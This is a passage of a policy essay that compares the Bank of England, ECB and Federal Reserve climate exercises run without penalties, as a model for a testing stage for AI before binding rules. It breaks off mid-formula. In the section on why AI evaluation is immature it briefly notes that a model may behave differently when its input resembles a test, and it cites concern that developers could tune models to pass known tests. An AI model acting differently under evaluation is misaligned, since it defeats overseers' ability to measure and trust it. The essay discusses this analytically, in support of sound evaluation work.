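# Exploratory exercises without penalties as a stage before binding AI evaluation

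## What an exploratory supervisory exercise is and why it is proposed for AI

An exploratory exercise is a test that a supervisor sets to learn about a risk, and about how well firms can measure it, without attaching a penalty or a capital requirement to the result. Financial supervisors have used such exercises for risks they considered serious but did not yet know how to measure. The main examples are the climate exercises run by the Bank of England in 2021-22, the European Central Bank in 2022 and the US Federal Reserve in 2023. Governments that test advanced AI models face a similar difficulty, because they want to know what the models can do before anyone has a method sound enough to write into law. The proposal is to start with a period of testing without penalties and introduce binding rules afterwards.

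### Capital and the ordinary stress test

A bank supervisor is a public authority that tries to keep banks from failing, or from doing much damage if they do. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, is responsible for the safety and soundness of individual firms. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee monitors the financial system as a whole. Supervisors collect data from banks, question their managers, publish statements of good practice, and tell a bank to hold more capital if they think it is too fragile.

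Capital is money that a bank does not have to pay back, mostly its shareholders' equity. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses, as Kathryn Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Suppose a bank has lent out £100 billion, of which £90 billion came from depositors and £10 billion from shareholders. If borrowers default on £4 billion, the shareholders' stake shrinks to £6 billion and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers default on £12 billion, the bank owes its depositors more than it owns. British rules set a minimum amount of capital that a bank must hold at all times, plus a buffer that it may draw on in bad years.

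A stress test estimates how much of that capital would survive a specified disaster. The supervisor writes a scenario, typically a deep recession with rising unemployment and falling house prices. According to Judge, the bank usually hands over its data and the regulator runs its own model to estimate the losses; the Bank of England uses both its own estimates and the banks'.

Suppose the £100 billion consists of £60 billion in mortgages and £40 billion in business loans, and the models predict that the recession would wipe out 2% of the first and 7% of the second. The losses come to £1.2 billion and £2.8 billion, so capital falls from £10 billion to £6 billion, or 6% of the original lending. The supervisor has announced in advance that banks should still have 7% at the worst point of the scenario, a figure known as the hurdle rate. This bank misses it by £1 billion. It would have needed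 £11 billion at the start, and the supervisor will normally expect it to find the difference by holding back dividends and share repurchases. (Real tests also count the bank's income over the scenario and weight each loan by its riskiness, but the logic is the same.)

The last step involves judgement. In its 2024 statement of how it tests banks, the Bank of England stresses that results inform a bank's buffer but do not mechanically determine it, because the PRA also weighs what it knows from day-to-day supervision. The test has force because the Bank can require a participating bank to submit a plan for raising capital afterwards, though the Bank says it had not done so since 2016.

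The result of the calculation depends on the predicted loss rates. Modellers can use earlier recessions to predict losses in a new one, but they have no such record for thirty years of climate policy. One modeller might therefore put the loss on business loans at 3% and another at 15%. At 3%, the example bank ends with £7.6 billion and passes, while at 15% it ends with £2.8 billion and has to find another £4.2 billion. A capital requirement based on either figure would reflect the modeller's assumptions more than the bank's financial strength.

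### What "no consequences" means

The Bank of England had a separate format for risks of this kind. Under the framework it adopted in 2015, it ran an annual solvency test, which examined the effects of an economic downturn and helped set capital buffers, and a "biennial exploratory scenario" for risks less closely tied to the economic cycle. It ran three exploratory scenarios, which covered low interest rates combined with stiffer competition, a severe shortage of liquidity, and climate change. From 2025 the Bank replaced the annual test with a Bank Capital Stress Test every other year and dropped the fixed timetable for exploratory exercises, but it kept the two kinds of exercise for different purposes. For the 2025 capital test, the Bank of England (2025) committed to publishing a result for each bank and using the results to set buffers.

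The Bank of England's *Key elements of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021) describes its climate exercise as exploratory "as opposed to a stress test" because expertise in modelling climate risk was "in its infancy". The Bank promised not to use the exercise to set capital requirements, and not to tie a firm's projected losses directly to actions that the firm had to take. It also said that it did not intend to publish individual firms' results. Publicity can harm a firm even without a formal penalty. Citigroup's market value fell by 6% after it failed the US test of 2014.

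So "no consequences" means that a firm cannot fail the exercise, and that the size of the loss it reports does not trigger extra capital requirements, a penalty or a compulsory remedy. The same document still allowed supervisors to use firms' submissions in shaping supervisory policy and in "further work between participants and supervisors", and it linked the exercise to expectations on climate risk that the PRA had published in 2019. After the exercise, the Bank of England's *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) announced that each firm would receive private feedback, with follow-up through ordinary supervision. It also stated that the findings would inform wider thinking on the role of capital requirements for climate risk.

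An exploratory exercise can also affect capital indirectly. The PRA may enlarge a bank's buffer if it judges the bank's risk management and governance to be significantly weak, whatever the source of that judgement. A bank with a very poor climate submission could therefore, in principle, have been given a larger buffer later. The 2024 statement also allows the Bank to use any stress test as an input to capital buffers, although it expects to use exploratory exercises for other purposes. The supervisor promises the exemption for a particular exercise and can change the terms for the next one.

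Supervisors already treat AI as a hazard to banks. The 2024 statement lists AI adoption among possible subjects for an exploratory exercise. In October 2026, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a test. The following month, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that threats from advanced AI would form part of the Bank's 2027 test of operational resilience, meaning firms' ability to keep services running through a cyberattack or similar disruption. The proposal discussed here would examine AI models and the companies that train them rather than banks.

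### Why AI evaluation counts as immature

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* describes several forms, including benchmarking (scoring a model on a fixed set of tasks), red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful or unwanted behaviour) and audits, and notes that evaluation may take place before or after a model's release. A tester quoted by the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean body that promotes AI testing, called running the tests "the easy part" and said the hard part was knowing which tests to run and how to read the results.

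One reason is elicitation, the effort and technique an evaluator puts into bringing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a difficult task when an evaluator poses it once in plain words, but succeed when another evaluator provides software tools, better instructions and a hundred attempts. A low score alone therefore does not show whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluator did not find it. Two developers who report results on the same test may have put quite different amounts of work into elicitation, much as two banks may run the same scenario through very different models.

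It is also unclear what score should cause concern. A bank's hurdle rate reflects a decision about how severe a downturn banks should survive, informed by long experience of actual downturns. Nobody has a comparable record for judging how much help with a cyberattack or a dangerous biological procedure is too much. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, an overview of lessons from eight other fields, reports that experts on genome editing and nanoscience had trouble defining risk thresholds in the abstract, and that the risks became easier to assess once a technology had a particular use. When a threshold for a general-purpose model is set before release, its particular uses are not yet known.

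Even a well-elicited score measured against an agreed threshold may be a poor guide to how a model behaves after release. Users make requests that no tester thought of, connect the model to other software and use it for purposes its developer did not foresee, so any test covers only a small part of the conduct that matters. A model may also respond differently when its input resembles a test. Loans do not react to being examined in this way, although the bank that holds them can prepare for an inspection.

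### The proposal

Applied to AI, the exploratory approach would run in four steps:

1. A public authority sets a common test for several developers and promises that no score will lead to a fine, a ban on release or any other legal sanction.
2. It compares what comes back, including the spread of estimates where developers measured the same thing, and learns which quantities they can measure, which they are guessing at and where data are missing.
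3. It turns the better practice into a standard method, with definitions, a minimum level of elicitation and rules for reporting.
4. It makes the method binding, so that a bad result, or a failure to carry out the test properly, has legal consequences.

The argument for waiting until the fourth step is that methods tend to stay fixed once they are written into law. For example, the agency that supervised the giant American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had a binding stress test whose statistical model rested on data available in 1993. It never updated the model, partly because the law required it to give the companies full details of any change. The test's worst case was a 13% fall in house prices, but prices fell by 18% in the financial crisis. The two companies passed the test comfortably and then needed $191 billion of public money.

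However, an exploratory stage delays binding rules, and while it lasts developers can keep releasing models regardless of test results. The first binding rule may not have to wait for a reliable score. A law could require developers to carry out evaluations competently and disclose how they did so, well before it attached a sanction to the result. There is disagreement about how much should wait for the fourth step.

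The comparison with finance is also imperfect because British banks took part in the climate exercise under a supervisor that already had legal powers over them, could demand their data and also ran a binding test of their solvency. Much of the pressure that banks still faced despite the promise of "no consequences" came from those powers and that test. An AI developer with no such supervisor would face much less pressure under the same promise.

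### Who has drawn lessons from bank tests

Several people have looked to bank stress tests for guidance on AI, though mostly to the binding kind. Judge's paper, subtitled *The Evolving Use of Bank Stress Tests*, is one of the eight case studies behind Microsoft's overview. In the published summary, she describes tests in which the regulator usually requires a bank to have more capital if the scenario would leave it too weak. She traces them to the US exercise of 2009, which regulators could make rigorous because Congress had already provided money for any bank that fell short and could not raise enough from investors. She does not recommend a stage without penalties in that summary, and the history she gives hardly suggests one, because the first modern stress test had consequences from the start. She comes closer to the exploratory idea when she remarks that banks' own internal tests give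 a separate view of the quality of their risk management.

Microsoft's overview places bank stress testing, along with cybersecurity, among the fields where testing may produce useful insight about risk "rather than primarily serve as a trigger for regulatory enforcement". That description fits the exploratory exercises well but the capital tests rather badly. This reading also suits Microsoft, which develops and sells AI. The overview reports that the experts agreed early design choices are difficult to undo later, which supports taking care over first steps. It also lists standardised testing among the qualities that make tests a reliable governance tool, but it does not set out a sequence from penalty-free exercises to binding rules.

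Nathan Barnard's case study for the Effective Altruism Forum, *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, is more directly about policy. It concludes that evaluators should keep the details of their tests secret so that developers cannot build models to pass them, that the testing authority needs independence from politics, and that evaluators paid by the firms they assess may repeat the failures of the credit rating agencies before 2008. None of its main findings concerns an exploratory stage, and the first poses a problem for the proposal, because standardising a method means telling developers a good deal about it.

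Two of Barnard's other findings bear on the fourth step. Banks developed stress tests for their own use in the 1990s, and regulators later built on those practices. Barnard infers that the practices of AI companies could plausibly become law in the same way. An exploratory exercise might speed that up by showing which practices deserve to become law. But he also judges that the 2008 crisis was critical to the adoption of the tests, and that good AI legislation will probably have to wait for a crisis too. If he is right, a well-run exploratory stage could produce a sound method without leading to a binding rule.

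Government exercises more generally give some reason for that worry. Van Loo (2022), in *Stress Testing Governance*, argues that they have too often failed to improve readiness much, noting that US agencies had rehearsed a pandemic arriving from China the year before COVID-19 and a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Katrina. The proposal for AI depends on what a test without penalties reveals about a risk and the firms exposed to it, and on whether binding rules then follow. The climate exercises allow a closer look at both questions.

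## How the climate exercises were designed and run

The Bank of England's climate exercise took about two and a half years, from a discussion paper in December 2019 to the published results in May 2022. The Bank spent much of that time on design and consulted the firms about it. It sent them draft data templates and a draft questionnaire in February 2021, took comments for about a month and published final versions in April. It launched the exercise on 8 June and gave firms until 13 October to respond, according to the Bank's *Guidance for participants of the 2021 Biennial Exploratory Scenario* (2021).

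### The Bank of England's exercise from start to finish

The Bank wanted to estimate how much money firms could lose from climate change, to find out how they would respond and how that would affect people who need loans and insurance, and to make firms better at managing the risk. The last aim explains much of the design, since firms would learn little if the Bank did the calculations for them.

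Seven banks and building societies, including Barclays, HSBC and Nationwide, took part. Together they accounted for about 70% of UK bank lending to households and businesses. The Bank of England also included large insurers and ten syndicates from the Lloyd's of London insurance market. No earlier exploratory scenario had covered both industries, and the Bank wanted to see how they affect each other. For example, if insurers stop covering houses on a flood plain, that also causes problems for the banks that hold the mortgages.

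Every firm worked through the same three scenarios, each running from 2021 to 2050. The Bank adapted them from a set produced by the Network for Greening the Financial System, an international group of central banks and supervisors. The scenarios cover transition risk and physical risk. Transition risk comes from the shift to a low-carbon economy, for example when a carbon tax ruins a coal company that owes a bank money. Physical risk comes from global warming, through floods, storms and heat.

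In the Early Action scenario, governments act immediately, and the price of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide in Britain and the EU rises gradually from about $30 to just under $900 by 2050. In Late Action, the price stays at $30 until 2030 and then jumps to more than $1,000, which causes a recession and pushes UK unemployment to 8.5%. Warming reaches 1.8°C in both. In No Additional Action, the carbon price never rises and warming reaches 3.3°C by 2050. Climate scientists would expect that much warming only later in the century, but the Bank of England moved the damage forward from 2050-80 so that it would fall within the scenario's 30 years. It also chose a pessimistic temperature path, at the 90th percentile of the scientific range.

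Firms applied these scenarios to their end-2020 balance sheets and, for the main loss figures, had to assume that those balance sheets stayed the same. For example, a cement maker with five years left on a loan would in reality repay it in 2025, well before the carbon price jumps in Late Action, but in the exercise the loan still has five years left in 2031 and in 2040. If the cement maker defaults, the bank records the loss, keeps the bad loan on its books and makes no new loan in its place. Firms also had to exclude ordinary economic growth, because thirty years of rising house prices would make almost any mortgage look safe and hide the effect of the climate.

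With a fixed balance sheet, the exercise estimates only how much a bank would lose if it kept today's lending in place for thirty years. This makes the scenarios easy to compare, and firms do not have to guess what they will look like in 2045. It also tends to raise the losses, as the Bank of England acknowledged, because a real bank would not keep lending to a failing industry for decades.

Assessing large corporate customers one by one took the most work. To do this properly, a bank had to find out what a company emitted and where its factories were, work out how far a carbon price would raise its costs, and judge whether it could pass those costs on to its own customers. The bank could take account of a company's plans to cut emissions only if the company was already carrying them out and was very likely to finish. The bank then used this information to estimate how likely the company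 was to default. Banks could assess smaller companies by theme or sector.

The Bank supplied paths for carbon prices, national output and 59 sectors of the UK economy, but firms had to fill in whatever else they needed and choose their own models. The Bank deliberately left the method open to make firms think, but this made their results harder to compare. When two banks gave different figures for the same company, the difference might reflect the loans, the models or the banks' opinions of the company's plans.

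Each firm filled in data templates with its projected losses at five-year intervals and answered a questionnaire on its methods, gaps in its data and plans for improvement. It also had to hand over the relevant board papers, list the committees that had approved its answers, and summarise what senior managers had challenged and what had changed as a result. Supervisors could use these documents to judge how seriously the firm's leadership had taken the work, which they could not judge from loss figures.

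Firms described their own responses in separate templates. In these they could drop the assumption of a fixed balance sheet and say, for instance, that they would lend less to oil producers or charge more for flood insurance. The Bank told them to decide as if they did not know what came next in the scenario.

The Bank returned to these responses in a second round, launched on 9 February 2022 with a deadline of 31 March. It asked firms a few more questions about strategy but did not ask them to update their loss projections (Bank of England, 2022). The Bank later concluded that firms still found it hard to consider their responses in any depth, partly because they had to guess what form climate policy would take.

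On 24 May 2022, the Bank published totals, breakdowns by industry, the range of firms' estimates and examples of good practice from the submissions. It shared its assessment of each firm privately with that firm.

### The European and American versions

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and must by law stress-test them every year. In 2022 it used the climate exercise to meet that duty, so it called the exercise a stress test, although the results had no direct capital consequences. The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) describes three modules.

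The first was a questionnaire about each bank's ability to run climate stress tests, including who was responsible for them, what data the bank had, and whether the results influenced its strategy. The ECB scored the answers from 1 (best) to 4 and told each bank how it compared with its peers.

For the second module, banks split their corporate lending and income among 22 industries with high emissions. They also reported the emissions and revenue of their 15 largest corporate customers in each industry. Several banks often lend to the same company, so the ECB could compare the figures they gave for it. Any disagreement about a company's emissions pointed to poor data, because only one figure could be correct.

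The third module was the stress test itself, which projected losses under several scenarios. Three scenarios covered 30 years and were much like the Bank of England's, except that banks could change their lending over time. A three-year scenario brought a sudden rise in the carbon price forward to 2022-24. Two more scenarios covered natural disasters, a drought with a heatwave and a continent-wide flood. The ECB set both on 1 January 2022 so that banks could use their year-end figures. In the flood scenario, house prices fell by 45% in the most exposed districts and by 4% in the least exposed.

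All 104 banks in the exercise completed the first two modules, but only 41 had to provide projections. In a presentation of the results, the ECB (2022) explained that it was allowing for banks' different levels of preparedness. This spared less prepared banks a task they might have done badly. But the loss figures therefore come from the more advanced banks, so the questionnaire is a better guide to the rest.

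The US Federal Reserve worked with just six banks: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. It assessed physical and transition risks in separate modules. The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) describes the physical module, in which a severe hurricane hits the north-east of the country under the climate expected in 2050. The banks estimated the effect on their property loans over one year in three cases: a loss expected once in 100 years, a loss expected once in 200 years on a hotter climate path, and the second case again with no insurance. They then repeated all three for a disaster of their own choosing in another region. In the transition module, they compared the effects on their corporate and commercial property loans of two ten-year paths, one with current policies and one leading to net zero emissions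 by 2050.

For each loan, the banks reported the probability that the borrower would default and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. Suppose a $1 million loan on a building has a 2% chance of default, and the bank would lose 40% of the loan in a default. The expected loss is $8,000. If a hurricane does uninsured damage to the building, its value falls relative to the debt, and the bank's model might raise the two figures to 5% and 60%. The expected loss would then be $30,000. Most of the banks worked roughly this way, keeping their existing credit models and changing the inputs. The weakness of this approach is that the models assume borrowers will behave in a changed climate as they did in the past.

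The Federal Reserve fixed the severity and region of the "common" hurricane but not its path, so banks modeled different storms. Some had outside vendors simulate thousands of storms, while others drew a track through the places where they had lent most. According to the Federal Reserve, prescribing one storm would have made the banks' estimates easier to compare, but that storm might have missed the loans that mattered to a particular bank.

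| | Bank of England, 2021-22 | ECB, 2022 | Federal Reserve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 banks and building societies, plus insurers | 104 banks, 41 of them for projections | 6 banks |
| Balance sheet date | End of 2020 | End of 2021 | End of 2022 |
| Scenarios | Three, of 30 years each | Three of 30 years, one of 3 years, a flood and a drought | Two disasters at several severities (1 year); two transition paths (10 years) |
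| Balance sheet during the scenario | Fixed, with responses reported separately | Fixed, except in the 30-year scenarios | Fixed |
| Main figures from banks | Cumulative loan losses | Income and emissions by industry; loan losses, and market losses in one scenario | Chance of default and share lost, loan by loan |
| Supervisor's treatment of the figures | Some staff adjustments to industry totals | Repeated queries, no supervisory overlays | No estimates of its own |
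| Results published | May 2022 | July 2022 | May 2024 |

### What the exploratory form made possible

Banks normally validate a model before relying on it. People who did not build the model examine its logic and, where they can, compare its past predictions with what happened. Nobody can make that comparison for a model of loan defaults under a carbon price of $900. The participant instructions, quoted in the *Governance and Risk Management* chapter of the Federal Reserve's 2024 report, therefore allowed banks to use models that had not been comprehensively validated. The normal standards still applied to any model a bank also used for everyday decisions or regular risk assessment.

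The banks used this freedom to grant themselves waivers from their internal policies, and most said there was no time for a full audit. They had a little over six months, as the instructions came out in mid-January 2023 and submissions were due on 31 July, according to Cadwalader's *Federal Reserve Announces Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise Details* (2023). The Bank of England likewise expected less validation than in its solvency test, though it still wanted firms to be confident in their models' outputs.

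If the supervisors had insisted on full validation, banks would probably have had to leave out the risks for which they had no established model. Relaxing the requirement let banks try to assess those risks, but neither the bank nor the supervisor could vouch for the answers. The American exception seems a sensible safeguard, because it stops a bank from using the exercise as an excuse to use an untested model in its actual lending.

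The ECB also relaxed its own checks. In its regular stress tests, supervisors can adjust a bank's figure if they do not believe it, which is called an "overlay". In 2022 the ECB applied no overlays and described its quality checks as "somewhat less intrusive" than usual. Between March and June, its staff still compared each submission with those of similar banks, sent the banks three rounds of queries, and made some banks change their inputs.

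The ECB left the banks' figures largely alone, which let it see what each bank could do by itself. Correcting every weak estimate might have improved the totals, but the ECB would have learned less about the banks. The drawback was that a bank that reported too small a loss could often keep that figure. The ECB gave the lack of overlays (supervisors' adjustments to banks' figures) as one of four reasons why the total loss significantly understated the real risk.

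The Bank of England published the firms' projections and, where it thought they had missed something, added its staff's estimate of how much larger the industry total might be. Readers could then see both the firms' answer and the size of the probable error. The Federal Reserve published only what the banks had told it. The Bank of England's approach looks better than either correcting the projections silently or leaving them uncorrected, but it requires a supervisor with enough expertise to make its own estimate.

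All three authorities also left out large risks. The Bank of England excluded losses on banks' trading, reasoning that traders buy and sell constantly, so their holdings on one day in 2020 have little bearing on a 30-year scenario. The exclusion also gave firms more time for the detailed work on corporate customers. Nor did the Bank ask for detailed projections of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets adjusted for their riskiness and determine how much capital it needs.

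The ECB's projections covered only about a third of the 41 banks' exposures, and its scenarios contained no recession. Even in the three-year scenario, where the carbon price jumped suddenly, the EU economy grew by 7.4% from 2021 to 2024, compared with 10.5% in the baseline. The Federal Reserve let participants choose whether to consider the wider effects of a hurricane, such as wrecked bridges and a depressed local economy. Most of them did not regard the two transition paths as stressful.

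A narrower exercise is easier to finish and lets firms examine what it covers in more depth. But its results do not show whether a bank would survive, and the Bank of England said it had not tried to measure the full effect on firms' income or capital. Such gaps would do more harm in a binding test, because the capital requirement would be too low and a bank could reduce it further by moving its risks into areas the test did not cover.

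### How each authority ruled out consequences

Exercises that were all called "exploratory" came with different promises about their consequences. The Bank of England promised not to use its exercise to set capital requirements, but it did not rule out supervisory follow-up, and it expected the evidence to show where a firm needed to take "more intensive action".

The ECB said that the exercise would have no direct effect on capital and that its findings would enter each bank's annual review "in an indirect and qualitative way only". In that review, supervisors assess a bank's business model, governance and risks. They were to consider climate as one influence among others, without a separate climate score, and no figure from the exercise would change the amount of capital that the ECB recommends on top of the binding minimum. However, the ECB also uses the review to set each bank's individual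 capital requirement, so weak governance could still raise that requirement indirectly, as in Britain.

The Federal Reserve went furthest in removing consequences for banks. It said its exercise "does not have consequences for bank capital or supervisory implications", and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that it would release no information about individual firms. The Federal Reserve also said that it neither prohibits nor discourages banks from serving any particular class of customer. Banks therefore had less to fear from answering honestly than in the British and European exercises, but the Federal Reserve had less scope to follow up on the answers. The British and European authorities could raise a poor submission with the bank the following month as part of their normal work.

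### The same form for other risks

Like the Bank of England, the ECB has used the format for risks other than climate. It runs a thematic test every other year, and in 2024, after its climate test, it examined how banks would recover from a successful cyberattack. This test also had no direct effect on capital.

The Federal Reserve has run exploratory analyses alongside its annual stress tests. In 2024 it looked at sudden strains on banks' funding and, for the largest banks, at what would happen if five big hedge funds failed at once. It reported the results in aggregate and did not use them to set capital requirements. The ordinary test, with its usual recession scenario, still counted toward each bank's requirements.

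## What the climate exercises revealed about firms' data and skills

The three climate exercises taught supervisors more about how firms measure climate risk than about how large the risk is. The submissions showed where firms lacked data, where their models did not reflect the scenario, how much they depended on outside vendors, and how little many firms had thought about strategy. All three authorities told readers to treat the loss estimates in the submissions with caution.

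Many euro-area banks were only just starting to include climate risk in their stress tests. The ECB's press release *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022) reported that around 60% of banks had no climate stress-testing framework. The ECB's full report makes a milder claim, that the same share lacked a "well-integrated" framework. The figure comes from a question about whether a bank's stress-testing framework currently included climate risk, to which 58.65% of banks answered no. A bank that had done a one-off climate study could also have answered no, so the report's wording is probably safer. Elderson (2022), vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, reported in *Climate Risk Stress Test 2022* that around 65% of banks scored "poorly" overall.

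### Missing data

To estimate how a carbon price would affect a customer, a bank first needs to know the customer's emissions. Companies report these in three parts. Scope 1 covers what the company itself emits, Scope 2 covers emissions from producing the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, from its suppliers to the users of its products. For a carmaker, Scope 3 includes emissions from making the steel it buys and from the petrol its customers burn. The ECB found that Scope 3 was the largest part in most of the industries it examined. It is also the hardest to calculate, because it has 15 elements.

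Many companies did not publish their emissions, so banks used proxies such as sector averages. According to Elderson, around 70% of the emissions figures that banks reported relied on proxies. A bank might, for example, assign the industry's average emissions per euro of sales to both a steelmaker that burns coal and one that runs on renewable electricity. A carbon price would then appear to hurt them equally, although it might ruin the coal-burning company and help its competitor.

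Banks also started from different estimates of the same company's current emissions, because they used different proxies or bought figures from different data providers. The ECB compared the Scope 3 figures that banks reported for 15 companies and found that they varied widely.

Mortgage lenders had similar trouble with energy performance certificates, which rate homes from A (most efficient) to G. In the ECB's exercise, 65% of banks had to use proxies for these ratings, often based on a building's age or energy costs, and 13% of the property securing banks' loans had no rating at all. The Bank of England found that much of Britain's housing also lacked an up-to-date certificate. A wrong estimate could greatly change the projected loss. In the Early Action scenario, British banks projected cumulative losses of about 36% on mortgages for homes rated F or G that could not be improved beyond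 that, because they assumed nobody could sell them. Such homes accounted for less than 1% of mortgage lending, but a bank without certificates could not tell which homes these were.

For the hurricane scenario in the American exercise, banks needed to know how each building was constructed and what insurance it had. According to the Federal Reserve, most lacked details of the buildings and relied largely on vendors' national or regional defaults. Some banks had no data on flood insurance outside the official flood zones and assumed that owners there had none.

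Some of the missing information was in the firms' own files. British banks struggled to assign their large corporate customers to industries consistently. American banks held information on borrowers' insurance but had not always recorded it in a form they could add up. In a separate part of the British exercise that covered lawsuits over climate change, insurers had difficulty finding and totalling the policies that contained a particular wording.

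AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms in Europe, complained that the ECB's announcement of the results focused on banks' shortcomings rather than on gaps in public data and scenarios. The complaint is reasonable for emissions data, and the ECB itself acknowledged that the lack of harmonised legislation on emissions disclosure and energy certificates had held banks back. It is less convincing when the missing information is a customer's industry, which the bank should know.

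### Models that barely reacted

Better data would not have changed some of the results much, because the banks' models hardly responded to the scenario. The ECB saw this by comparing scenarios. A delayed, disorderly transition did much more damage to some industries than an orderly one, so loans to those industries should have defaulted more often. But apart from mining, the default rates that banks projected differed little between industries. In the scenario without new climate policies, banks' estimates of how much they would lose on a defaulted loan also did not follow the fall in industries' output.

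The flood scenario gave a simpler check. It assumed that house prices fell by 19% in medium-risk districts and by 45% in high-risk ones. A €160,000 loan on a €200,000 home, for example, would go from 80% of the home's value to 99% in a medium-risk district and 145% in a high-risk one. The ratios that banks reported should therefore have differed clearly between the two kinds of district, but they did not always do so.

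Most banks had added a few climate variables to their existing credit models, often only a carbon price. About 10% of the banks that made projections based them entirely on ordinary economic variables, with no climate factors. Another 10% or so did much better, modelling both the direct cost of carbon and its indirect effects through the economy, and using actual data to analyse large customers one by one.

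Many British life insurers made a more specific error. According to the Bank of England, they used simple models in which a company's share price moved in line with its income, and ignored the effect of debt. Suppose a company is worth £100 million and owes £60 million, which leaves £40 million for shareholders. If its value falls by 10%, shareholders are left with £30 million, a loss of 25%. A model that ignores the debt would put their loss at 10%.

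Firms were better at organising themselves to manage climate risk than at measuring it. The Bank of England reported good progress in making senior managers responsible for climate risk and setting up committees, which firms could fit into their existing structures. Few banks had developed numerical measures of how much climate risk they were willing to take. In the euro area, 93% of the banks with a climate stress-testing framework had a process for validating it, but in three-quarters of cases the same business area developed and validated the framework.

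The ECB also found that in every area it assessed, at least some banks had coped satisfactorily. This is encouraging for the idea of turning better practice into a standard method, because a supervisor can point to what a bank has already done.

### Dependence on vendors

Few British banks had built their own climate models, and many relied on a small number of outside companies. Buying a model is often sensible, since a bank can't reasonably be expected to employ flood scientists. But the buyer has to understand the model well enough to notice when it does not fit the scenario, and the Bank of England found that this understanding varied considerably between firms.

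A large proportion of general insurers could not make their models match the physical conditions that the Bank had prescribed. The more sophisticated insurers identified and adjusted for the limitations of their vendors' models, and typically projected significantly higher losses. In total, insurers projected that average annual losses on their UK business would rise by around 50% by the end of the No Additional Action scenario. Bank staff repeated the analysis with more conservative assumptions and found that the increase could be up to four times as large. Annual losses that started at £100 million would rise to £150 million on the insurers' figures and to as much as £300 million on the staff's. The staff figure is the top of a range, not a best estimate, but the Bank did conclude that insurers as a group had understated the effect of flooding in Britain.

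American banks told the Federal Reserve that they could not independently assess how well the models they had bought from vendors performed, because the models were proprietary and there was little historical data to compare them with. In *US banks seek to open vendors’ black box on green data* (2024), the trade publication Risk.net described this as a frustration that the banks and the Federal Reserve shared. Some banks wanted to build more of their own models, while others planned to keep looking for better products.

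Dependence on vendors also makes it harder to compare firms. If five banks buy the same flood model, they will tend to report similar losses and make the same mistakes. A supervisor who looks only at how closely their results agree could mistake that agreement for a sign of a mature method.

### One plan for every scenario

British firms gave much the same response to all three scenarios. They mostly followed the net-zero plans they had already published, and banks proposed to cut lending to broadly the same industries each time, especially oil and gas extraction, petroleum manufacturing and mining. In the No Additional Action scenario, the carbon price never rises, so oil producers face no new carbon tax, but banks still planned to withdraw from oil much as they did in the scenarios where the price approaches or exceeds $900.

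In the second round, the Bank of England asked firms to suppose that their losses were twice as large as they had projected. Firms replied that they would try to act faster, but the overall size of their planned withdrawal from carbon-intensive industries hardly changed. Their plans evidently did not depend much on the losses they had spent months estimating, although a bank that has publicly promised to reach net zero by 2050 may mean to keep that promise whatever governments do.

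The Bank also asked firms to assume that their competitors were doing the same. Banks then recognised that they might not be able to withdraw credit from smaller borrowers without making them insolvent, since no other lender would step in. Few had dealt with this problem in the first round. This is useful for a supervisor to know, and no bank could have learned it by looking only at its own loans.

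Firms saw more business opportunities, such as lending to renewable energy companies, in the scenarios with climate policies. General insurers planned to charge more for flood cover in the No Additional Action scenario, and their answers implied that about 7% of the UK households they insured could lose cover, either because no insurer would take them or because they could not afford the premium. Banks planned to lend less on homes at higher physical risk, so the same households might lose both their insurance and their access to a new mortgage.

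The ECB also found that, whatever the scenario, banks mostly said they would reduce lending to the most polluting industries and support the others or adjust passively. When describing their future action, 61% of banks gave no concrete targets.

Climate risk also had little influence on everyday lending. According to the ECB's press release, 20% of banks considered it when granting loans. The figure in the full report covers only banks with a climate stress-testing framework, 19% of which used it to inform lending. If both figures come from the same answers, only about 8 of the 104 banks used a framework this way. Around 40% of the banks with a framework did not consider its results when carrying out their business strategy.

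### When several banks estimate the same thing

The clearest evidence that methods were immature comes from customers who borrowed from more than one bank. About a fifth of the British banks' most significant corporate lending went to such customers. On average, the highest estimate of a shared customer's loss rate was around ten times the lowest.

To illustrate this, Bank of England staff took the highest loss rate that any bank had given for each shared customer and applied it to every bank's lending to that customer. In Early Action, this raised total losses on shared customers to 2.31 times what the banks had submitted. Using the lowest rates instead reduced losses to 0.21 times the submitted figure. The results for Late Action were almost the same.

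The bank with the highest figure for a cement maker was not necessarily the one with the highest figure for an airline. Across whole corporate loan books, the highest projected loss rate was typically only about twice the lowest, rather than ten times, probably in part because harsh and lenient judgements within a bank offset each other.

Poor methods explain only part of the tenfold difference, because the banks had also made different types of loan to these customers and held different opinions of the customers' plans to cut emissions.

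The American comparison removes one of these complications, because the Federal Reserve looked at how much the path to net zero raised a corporate borrower's chance of default, which depends mainly on the borrower and much less on the security for the loan. For more than 20% of loans to shared customers, the banks' estimates of the increase differed by over one percentage point, and for almost 6% they differed by over five. Across all corporate loans, the average chance of default was only about 0.3 percentage points higher on the net-zero path, so for a substantial minority of shared customers the banks disagreed by more than the typical size of the effect they were trying to measure. That average covers the whole decade, though, while the comparison of shared customers uses the year with the largest effect.

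The proposal for AI depends on similar comparisons between developers, so it matters what a spread of estimates can show. Suppose two banks have made loans on identical terms to the same company. Bank A's estimate of its loss is *R* + *c* + *a*, where *R* is the loss that would really occur in the scenario, *c* is an error that both banks share, and *a* is Bank A's own error. Bank B's estimate is *R* + *c* + *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives

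(*R* + *c* + *a*) − (*R* + *c* + *b*) = *a* − *b*.

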